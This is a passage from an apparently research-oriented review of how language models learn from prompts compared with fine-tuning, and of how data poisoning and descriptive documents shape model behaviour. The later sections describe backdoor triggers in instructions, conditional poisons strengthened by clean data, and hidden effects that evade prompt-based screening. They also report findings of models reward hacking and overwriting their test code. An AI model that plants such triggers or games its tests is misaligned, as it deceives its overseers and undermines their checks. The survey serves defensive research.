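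1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten correct examples and a new country. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar{a}_h$ for head $h$.
2. Shuffle the answers within the examples, so that Japan may go with Santiago. The model should now give a lower probability to the right answer for the new country.
3. Run the shuffled prompt $\tilde{x}$ again, but replace the output of one head, $a_h$, with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

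$$p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. The sum of their averages for the capitals task is its function vector:

$$v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h.$$

5. Add $v$ to the activations in a new run, about a third of the way through the layers. If the prompt contains only "Egypt" and the model answers "Cairo", the vector has supplied the task.

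In GPT-J, the ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early and middle layers. The method works only if shuffling the answers makes the model perform worse, since otherwise the heads would have no lost performance to restore. Shuffling should hurt performance a lot when the task is naming capitals, because a shuffled answer is rarely right by chance, unlike a random label for a film review.

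In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to instructions. A larger Llama model wrote the instructions for 50 simple tasks. In place of shuffled examples, they used text that gave no information about the task, such as an unrelated passage or the instruction for another task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither examples nor an instruction.

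They then compared the 20 strongest heads for instructions with the 20 strongest for examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. These overlaps are small but larger than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs with the other. Selecting heads with instructions and recording their outputs with examples usually worked better than the reverse. The effects of instructions were also spread across more heads than those of examples.

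Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from the larger size of the combined vector.

Vectors from examples worked in models that had only been pretrained, while vectors from instructions worked much better after further training. In OLMo-2, an open model with a released version for each training stage, the instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. However, in both sizes of Llama, the number of shared heads was the same before and after instruction tuning, so learning to follow instructions did not merge the two mechanisms.

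It is therefore unsafe to treat instructions and examples as interchangeable, even when they produce the same answers. A monitor that tracked only the 20 example heads would miss 13 to 16 of the 20 most important instruction heads. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with very short answers, and a different method might still find a shared representation. The evidence also covers only prompts, so the different heads don't show that descriptions and demonstrations change the weights differently, but they remove one reason to assume that the changes are the same.

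### Examples as evidence about a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a pretraining document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer these hidden features from the beginning of the text. Given a prompt, the model infers the task the examples share in the same way. On a small artificial dataset of such documents, in-context learning emerged both in transformers and in an older kind of network without attention.

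Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that can be fitted to a model's behaviour. Let $c$ be a persona and $c'$ its absence. After $N$ examples of the persona's answers, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid \text{prompt})}{p(c' \mid \text{prompt})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the starting belief and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. When $\alpha$ is positive, each further example counts for less, whereas in Tong and colleagues' theory equally informative examples all add the same amount. The last term covers activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations with strength $m$, much as the function-vector method does.

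Suppose a model is not steered and starts with a 1% probability of answering in character, so $b$ is about −4.6. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of $N$.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of answering in character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 4 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 16 | −0.6 | 36% |
| 36 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.4 | 97% |

The log odds change smoothly, but the behaviour changes rather suddenly, with the probability passing 50% at about 21 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would bring this point down to about 7 examples.

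Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, after up to 128 examples. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fitting. For reversed sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96. These correlations are high, but the formula has four adjustable numbers, and the test involved filling gaps in smooth, averaged curves rather than predicting behaviour on a new persona.

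The formula suggests why a prompt test can miss an effect. If a model starts at log odds of −10, nine examples with the strength used above would raise the probability of the bad behaviour about twentyfold, from about 0.005% to 0.09%. Even then, 480 independent answers would not show the behaviour at all about 65% of the time. A defender who could read the model's probabilities, instead of only sampling its answers, would see the increase.

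Random labels are harder for this account to explain. Bigelow and colleagues assume that an example counts against a rule when its label contradicts the rule. In a two-label task, random labels favour neither the normal rule nor the reversed one, so the model should stay as confident as it was at the start. But Kossen and colleagues found that models eventually became less confident with random labels than with correct ones, and the difference was larger in longer prompts. A Bayesian learner could behave this way if it also considered the possibility that the labels are random.

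Kossen and colleagues also changed the labelling rule partway through the prompt. One version gave normal labels followed by the same number of reversed labels, another put the reversed labels first, and a third alternated the two. A learner that ignored order would make the same predictions after all three, but the models usually favoured whichever rule had come last.

This rules out a learner that treats the examples as an unordered set, but not one that expects the task to change within a prompt and should therefore give recent examples more weight. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes another finding against the Bayesian view: language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a model's prediction stay the same on average when the next example comes from its own predictions, provided the order of examples carries no information. A Bayesian learner's predictions should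 therefore not shift in a predictable direction.

The Bayesian account therefore describes the typical learning curve well, but it fits some of the contrary evidence only if we assume that the learner is considering additional hypotheses. Being able to add hypotheses in this way makes the account hard to refute and limits what it can predict about a new prompt.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

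A different theory is that a model trains a small internal model while it reads the prompt. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that one simplified attention layer can exactly reproduce one step of gradient descent on a linear model.

Take the prediction $\hat{y} = wx$, where $w$ starts at zero, and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. For squared error, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

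$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i \,(x_i x).$$

The second formula is also a form of attention. The layer compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying the two, and uses the result to weight that earlier input's answer. Ordinary attention also passes these results through softmax, which makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to one, but the simplified layer omits this step.

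Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.4. Gradient descent sets $w$ to $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6. Attention computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6)$, which is also 6. The attention layer reaches this answer without changing any of its own weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the construction shows only what a transformer could do, not what language models do. The supporting experiments trained transformers directly on sequences of example problems, often from the same family as the test problems, such as linear regression. Language models instead learn to predict ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges during that training.

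They also argue that the construction needs implausible weights. In a model of LLaMa's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices would have to be zero, and real matrices are far less sparse. This objection seems weaker to the extent that the same computation could be done in different coordinates, using matrices with few zeros. A better objection is that one of the matrices contains $\eta/N$, so a model with fixed weights would have to adjust to the number of examples.

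The order of examples is a more direct problem. It matters a lot in a prompt, but it can't affect a gradient step on a whole batch, which adds up the examples' contributions. Order does affect versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time, but in tests with LLaMa-7B, changing the order had a much larger effect on the prompted model than on models fine-tuned with those versions.

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with real fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples from four classification datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in one layer, with up to 200 passes through the examples. Prompting was usually more accurate. On AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

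Prompted and fine-tuned models also ranked possible next tokens differently. Their ten most likely tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. But fine-tuned models with different learning rates or training lengths often had little overlap with each other either, so the low overlap between prompted and fine-tuned models may be partly due to the fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning for 200 passes over eight examples is also very different from the few small steps in the theory.

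These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. They do not rule out the possibility that some part of the model runs a procedure like gradient descent on an internal model that nobody has found.

A prompt can also be equivalent to a weight change without resembling a training step. Dherin and colleagues showed this for one kind of layer, and Chlon and Huang (2026) derived a related result for ordinary attention in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. They treat what an attention head has stored from the prompt as a weight change whose step sizes the model recomputes for every question. Fine-tuning applies the same change to every question, so it can imitate a prompt well on one question and badly on the next.

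### How many bits a prompt or a training run saves

Chlon and Huang compare prompts and fine-tuning by how much each improves a model's predictions. If the model gives the right answer a probability $p$, encoding that answer takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The gain from some data is the number of bits it saves on the answer to a new question:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{answer})}.$$

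Write $Q$ for the answer, and $Z$ for what the model keeps from the data. For a prompt, $Z$ is the model's stored record of the text, and for fine-tuning it is the new weights. Let $P_Q$ be the true distribution of answers and $p_0$ the original model's distribution. The average gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q; Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss}.$$

The first term is the information the model has stored about the answer. The second is a correction to the model's prior, which measures how far its original distribution over answers was from the true one. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best ones possible from what it has stored.

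Suppose a model has to sort news articles into four equally common topics. Before seeing any examples, it splits 25% of its probability evenly among the four allowed labels and puts the other 75% on words that aren't labels.

| What the model has learned | Probability of the right label | Bits needed | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.25% | 4 | 0 |
| The label space | 25% | 2 | 2 |
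| The label space and the right label | 100% | 0 | 4 |

Learning the label space corrects the prior and gains 2 bits. Learning which label is right gains up to 2 more. If the model has stored enough to identify the right label but assigns it a probability of only 70%, the decoding loss is about 0.5 bits, so the total gain is about 3.5 bits.

A context that carries no information about the answer can still correct the prior. Chlon and Huang say this is why examples with random labels help, since they show the format, the label space and the subject matter. The four-label case shows two problems with this appealing explanation.

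A model that learns only the label space still has to guess among the four topics. Learning the label space also can't improve scores under the direct method that Min and colleagues used, because that method compares only the allowed labels, and raising all four probabilities from 6.25% to 25% doesn't change which is highest. Correcting the model's prior could improve scores if the model had favoured one label too much, but the gain would come from removing that bias, not from learning which words are allowed.

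The other problem is that randomly labelled examples may still carry information about the answer. Their inputs are still news articles and their labels are still topics, so the model can infer that the task is to sort articles by topic, which it may already do well. If it then gave the right label a probability of 90%, the gain would be 3.8 bits. This is far above the 2-bit limit for an uninformative context in this example, so the prompt must have carried information even though the labels were random.

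One could defend the explanation by treating the task as fixed, but the decomposition would then no longer distinguish between what a model learns from the labels and what it learns from the rest of the prompt. With a fixed task, the right topic for a new article doesn't depend on the other articles in the prompt, so the information term is zero. Given the new article, the true distribution puts all its probability on one label, and the prior correction can cover the full 4 bits. But by the same reasoning, correctly labelled examples would carry no information either.

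Task recognition better explains the random-label result, and the decomposition is a way to measure how much task recognition helps. Min and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because scores usually fell when unrelated news sentences replaced the inputs. Measuring the information term would require a set of possible tasks and their probabilities, since without those it is unclear how much an example's input reveals.

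### What each theory implies about training

The gradient-descent theory seems to make the strongest prediction about transfer. If reading examples were equivalent to fine-tuning on them, a prompt would be an excellent test of training data. Shen and colleagues' comparisons contradict this equivalence, as do cases where models could reverse facts in a prompt but not after fine-tuning on them. Even the original construction doesn't predict transfer to the weights, because its gradient step changes a small model represented in the activations, not the transformer's weights.

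The Bayesian theory predicts transfer only if we also assume that training changes the starting belief $b$, so that its effect adds to that of prompt examples. The persona experiments fitted such a sum only roughly. Bigelow and colleagues tested prompts and steering, not training, and their formula doesn't predict how far a given document would move $b$. The formula can fit the finding that insecure code misaligns a model only through fine-tuning, if the prompt's effect was too small to see, but it gives no reason to expect that finding.

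Chlon and Huang's decomposition gives prompts and fine-tuning the same upper limit on the average gain, not the same gain. Let $S$ be the information about the answer that the model fails to store, and $D$ the decoding loss. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_{\text{prompt}}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_{\text{training}}] = (S_{\text{training}} - S_{\text{prompt}}) + (D_{\text{training}} - D_{\text{prompt}}).$$

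If a prompt fits in a transformer's context window, the transformer can keep all of it, so $S_{\text{prompt}}$ is zero. Fine-tuning can still outperform prompting by using the information better.

In their experiments, prompting sometimes beat fine-tuning and sometimes lost to it. They trained a small transformer to learn regression problems from examples in its context. When all the examples fit in the context window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse, and prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test block of 16 examples. When the model could read only the last 8 examples, fine-tuning on the full set overtook prompting at 128 examples. With GPT-2 and passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even though the four passages fit in the window.

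Chlon and Huang also derive a quantity that is closer to what a defender needs. Let $g_D$ be the gradient of the log probability of a training document, and $g_Q$ the gradient of the log probability of some reply. The transfer ratio is

$$r = \frac{g_Q \cdot g_D}{g_D \cdot g_D}.$$

For each bit that training saves on the document, it saves about $r$ bits on the reply. Suppose training on an article about a German-speaking assistant saves 40 bits on the article. If $r$ averages 0.05 for a German reply to an English question, training saves 2 bits on that reply, making it four times as likely. If $r$ is zero, the model can memorize the article without becoming any more likely to answer in German. In Chlon and Huang's example, the gradients for a fact and its reversal are at right angles, which makes $r$ zero.

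The ratio depends on both the document and the reply, so it gives no general ranking of descriptions and demonstrations. It could explain why a description sometimes changes behaviour and sometimes only teaches the model to repeat it. A defender could calculate the starting ratio for a suspicious document and a harmful reply with one gradient calculation for each and no training run. But the derivation assumes training in very small steps, and the ratio changes as the weights change, so a value near zero at the start doesn't guarantee that the document will have no effect after training on thousands of others.

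## Poisoning experiments compared with the prompt results

An attacker who controls part of a training set can alter the answers in demonstrations, alter the instructions attached to them, or add documents that describe how a model behaves. In the German case, the attacker could put German replies in the conversations, change the instruction above some of them, or add articles about the assistant's habit of replying in German. The poisoning experiments give much more reason to worry about these attacks than the prompt experiments do, since prompted models often tolerate wrong answers and ignore irrelevant instructions.

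### Altered instructions with correct answers

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instructions, not the inputs or answers, on a small share of the training items, in some cases 1%. They fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 models on four classification datasets. Attack success is the share of test items that the model wrongly gives the attacker's chosen label when the altered instruction is present.

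| Dataset | Altered instruction related to the task | Altered instruction unrelated to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99% | 96% |
| Hate speech | 95% | 98% |
| Emotions in tweets | 88% | 28% |
| Types of question | 99% | 100% |

The paper claims a success rate of more than 90% on four datasets. The average was 95%, but the rate on the tweets did not exceed 90%. Of five attacks that instead altered the inputs, the best averaged only 46%. The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test items.

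These results fit poorly with the claim that instructions are idle in training, since changing nothing but instructions gave the attacker control of the answers. They don't contradict Webson and Pavlick's results, though, because the template there was the same in every training item. The altered instructions here accompanied only items with one particular answer. If $i$ is the instruction and $y$ the answer, the instruction supplies

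$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid i)}{p(y)}$$

bits about the answer. This is zero for a template that never changes. If two labels are equally common and an instruction always comes with the same one, it is 1 bit. A model that could already classify every review wouldn't need that bit, because all the answers are correct. But a model that is still learning can lower its loss by relying on the instruction, and no training item counts against this shortcut.

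The shortcut depends little on what the instruction means. Unrelated instructions worked as well as related ones on three of the four datasets. The exception was the tweets, which Xu and colleagues overlook when they write that unrelated instructions did well on all four. The presence of an instruction can therefore determine the model's answer even when its meaning has no effect. A defender who didn't check the instructions, reasoning that models learn equally well from irrelevant ones, would miss the only part of the data that the attacker changed.

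None of this is evidence about descriptions, because the altered instruction is a trigger and is still in the input when the model misbehaves.

Adding two correct examples per label to the prompt lowered the backdoor attack's success on film reviews from 97% to 49% with LLaMA2-70B, which fits the theory that correct examples can outweigh a misleading instruction. A tester who includes such examples will therefore underestimate the backdoor. The chat version of the model was harder to poison, with 76% success, and Xu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may mitigate such attacks. But that training came before the poisoning, so the result doesn't show that it would remove a backdoor already in place. Further fine-tuning of the FLAN-T5 models on a different dataset left attack success between 74% and 100%.

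### Poisoned answers and the clean data around them

Souly and colleagues' 250-document finding comes from 72 models that they trained from scratch, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned items, both for this model and for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

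In prompts, by contrast, proportions matter, as when true examples diluted the false ones given to Gemini 3 Pro. But proportions can matter in training too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on fine-tuning with 6,000 answers in different mixtures of correct and incorrect. Misalignment appeared only once the share of incorrect answers reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%.

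The trigger probably explains much of this. Correct answers to ordinary questions contradict a habit of answering wrongly, but not a habit of doing so only when a trigger is present. Clean data can therefore dilute an unconditional poison and leave a conditional one intact. The condition can be a task rather than a special string. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied attacks that plant biased content in the answers to a single task. The training data combined 10 to 50 poisoned items with 1,000 clean ones from other tasks, so none of the clean items contradicted the poison.

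Clean data can even make a poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone gave no German replies. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

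This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of the trait. Subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three settings without this requirement. The percentages below are from tests in which the cue was present.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
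|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Replies in German | 0% | 72% |
| Names of birds that are no longer in use | Nineteenth-century persona | 8% | 72% |
| Reward hacking with an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Marked images of digits with a wrong label | The same error on other marked digits | 10% | 61% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. The misalignment result is the smallest but perhaps the most worrying. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers about 4% of the time under that prompt, so a defender who trained a model on the poisoned items alone would have seen almost no effect.

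Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by an ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned item contains both the task, such as listing numbers, and the cue, such as the name, so the data don't show which of them goes with the trait. Training then ties the trait mostly to the task, and it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean items with the same task but without the cue or the trait rule out the task, which leaves the cue. In their regression model, the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present is

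$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean items, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean items to 1 for closely matched ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the cue.

With their illustrative values of 50 for $a$ and 1,500 for $c$, 5,000 poisoned items alone give 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean items raises this to about 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The experimental results mostly fit this pattern. The model never answered in German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, but some general datasets slightly strengthened the poison's effect in the reward-hacking experiment.

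The formula also suggests how this result fits with the near-constant number of poisoned documents. When matched clean data is plentiful, the last term almost disappears and $L$ depends only on $n_p$. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data always included equal numbers of poisoned items and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so the contrast was there from the start. But the formula is a simplification, since it implies that no amount of poisoned data can work alone, and Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The language-model experiments cover only two small models, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining.

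Later training can remove a poison or only hide it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that just 35 steps of training on correct health advice cut a misaligned model's misalignment to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 items of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when a system prompt resembled the coding data. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor that switches language, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

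### Documents that describe behaviour

Documents can change a model's behaviour without demonstrating it, but in the experiments so far this took far more text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One described Claude as a model that always exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and the other as a model that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Both used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the models trained on them should come mainly from what the documents claimed.

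In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In a Claude Haiku base model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The harmful documents increased reward hacking even though the test prompts contained examples of good behaviour. However, one of the larger models showed no increase, and the most blatant behaviour stayed rare. After simple training in answer format, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the code that tested its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

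Realistic post-training removed the increase in tampering with tests and nearly all of the increase in deception. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every method, though some may be noise. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They applied supervised training and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that using both in sequence, as is usual, would remove more. However, one of their additional experiments suggests that the harmful documents can leave a hidden effect. After supervised training, all the models rarely reasoned about how to maximize reward. When reinforcement learning then rewarded hacking, the models that had seen the harmful documents reasoned this way much more often than the others.

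Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of including descriptions of AIs from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In two cases they added documents about AIs that behave badly or well, which made up about 1% of the data. Each test question presents a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

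| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The harmful documents had a surprisingly weak effect, raising misalignment by six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all elsewhere. This is possibly because ordinary text about AI had already caused much of the misalignment, as the result of removing it suggests. After identical post-training, the model that had seen the extra harmful documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They also report that adding harmful documents late in pretraining had a larger effect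 and could raise misalignment even after post-training, so the documents still matter.

The helpful documents had a more lasting effect. When a system prompt asked the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These documents are less purely descriptive than those about Claude and reward hacking, because they recount what an AI did in a particular situation and why. Each condition also had only one training run, and the models chose between two written options, which is very different from taking actions.

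An attacker would find it much harder to supply as much text as the studies of descriptions used than to supply 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, while the documents about Claude exploiting its grading came to 150 million and those about misaligned AIs to about 5.5 billion. Neither study of descriptions looked for the smallest amount that works, and Hu and colleagues saw changes after about 14 million tokens, so the real gap may be smaller. Neither shows that a few hundred descriptions could do what 250 poisoned documents did, but the results do show that descriptions can't be assumed harmless.

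### Screening training data in a prompt

*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested on ordinary data whether an example's effect in a prompt predicts its effect in training. The researchers put one training example in the prompt and counted how often it raised the probability of the right answer to a test question. They compared this score with an estimate of the example's influence through training. That estimate is the product of two gradients, which also appears in the numerator of Chlon and Huang's transfer ratio.

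When the training examples and the test questions came from the same instruction dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 for Pythia-1B and 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B. When the training examples came from other kinds of data, the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.21. In those cases the gradient estimate still agreed fairly well with the effect of a real training step, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.88, so the rankings diverged because the prompt was no longer a good guide.

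Developers can still use prompts to select training data for a known purpose. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) proposes scoring each example by how much it helps with related instructions when placed in the prompt. A defender against poisoning usually doesn't know which tasks to check, because the harm may appear in tasks that look nothing like the data, as when number lists change the language of a reply. Training can also give a model an ability that prompts fail to reproduce. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model learned through training to turn four whole numbers into four others by a fixed rule, and no prompt tested matched it, even with 128 examples of the rule.

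In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a shortcut that uses activations instead of a prompt. They averaged the untrained model's activations over the training data, then added this average to its activations, at an adjustable strength, while it answered test questions. The data looked harmless but came from earlier work on giving models hidden preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

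| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The UK | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method predicted the effect well for pandas and the UK, greatly underestimated it for Reagan, and got the direction wrong for New York. Even the good predictions overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the best result. A defender who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose the strength that way.

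Another option is to ask a model to predict the effect of training on the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, showed 17 frontier models 100 examples from a training set and asked for the probability that fine-tuning would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every harmful case above every harmless one, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45. A purpose-built system scored 0.80 by combining an AI's audit of the data with other information, including how often that misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs.

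Even the better system would make many errors in practice. Its accuracy was about 70% on a test set in which half the cases were harmful. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, and 22% of cases are harmful, as in the original test data. Then about 61% of its alarms would be false, and about 11% of the cases it cleared would be harmful.

Watching how a prompted model behaves is a different test from asking for a forecast, but it can also produce both misses and false alarms, and the poisoning experiments add new ways for this to happen. The test can miss a poison when the prompt lacks the trigger or the contrasting clean data. Clarke and colleagues' number lists had no visible effect even when a model trained on them alone, so a defender who pasted a sample into a prompt would be unlikely to notice anything. With poisoned instructions, each item can look like a correct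 answer to a slightly odd instruction, because the harmful pattern exists only across items.

False alarms are likely when a prompted model goes along with a text that would have little lasting effect in training. For example, a model prompted with a story about a scheming AI could easily continue in character. Yet in Tice and colleagues' main experiment, a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved slightly better after post-training than one trained without them. A defender who discarded every text that produced bad behaviour when used as a prompt might also discard accounts of AIs that consider a harmful action and reject it, which were part of the most useful material in that study.

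A small training run avoids some of these errors, but only if it includes the clean data that will accompany the suspicious data. Measuring the model's internal features may give an earlier warning than testing its answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a feature linked to misalignment was already active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, although the model did not yet misbehave in tests.

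Sun and colleagues audit the finished model instead. They compare its output with that of the original model across 141 tasks, pick the tasks where the two differ most, and look for content that recurs only after fine-tuning. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method detected poisoning more reliably where the attack had worked better, and it produced few false alarms on clean models. The auditor needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one, but doesn't need to see the training data.
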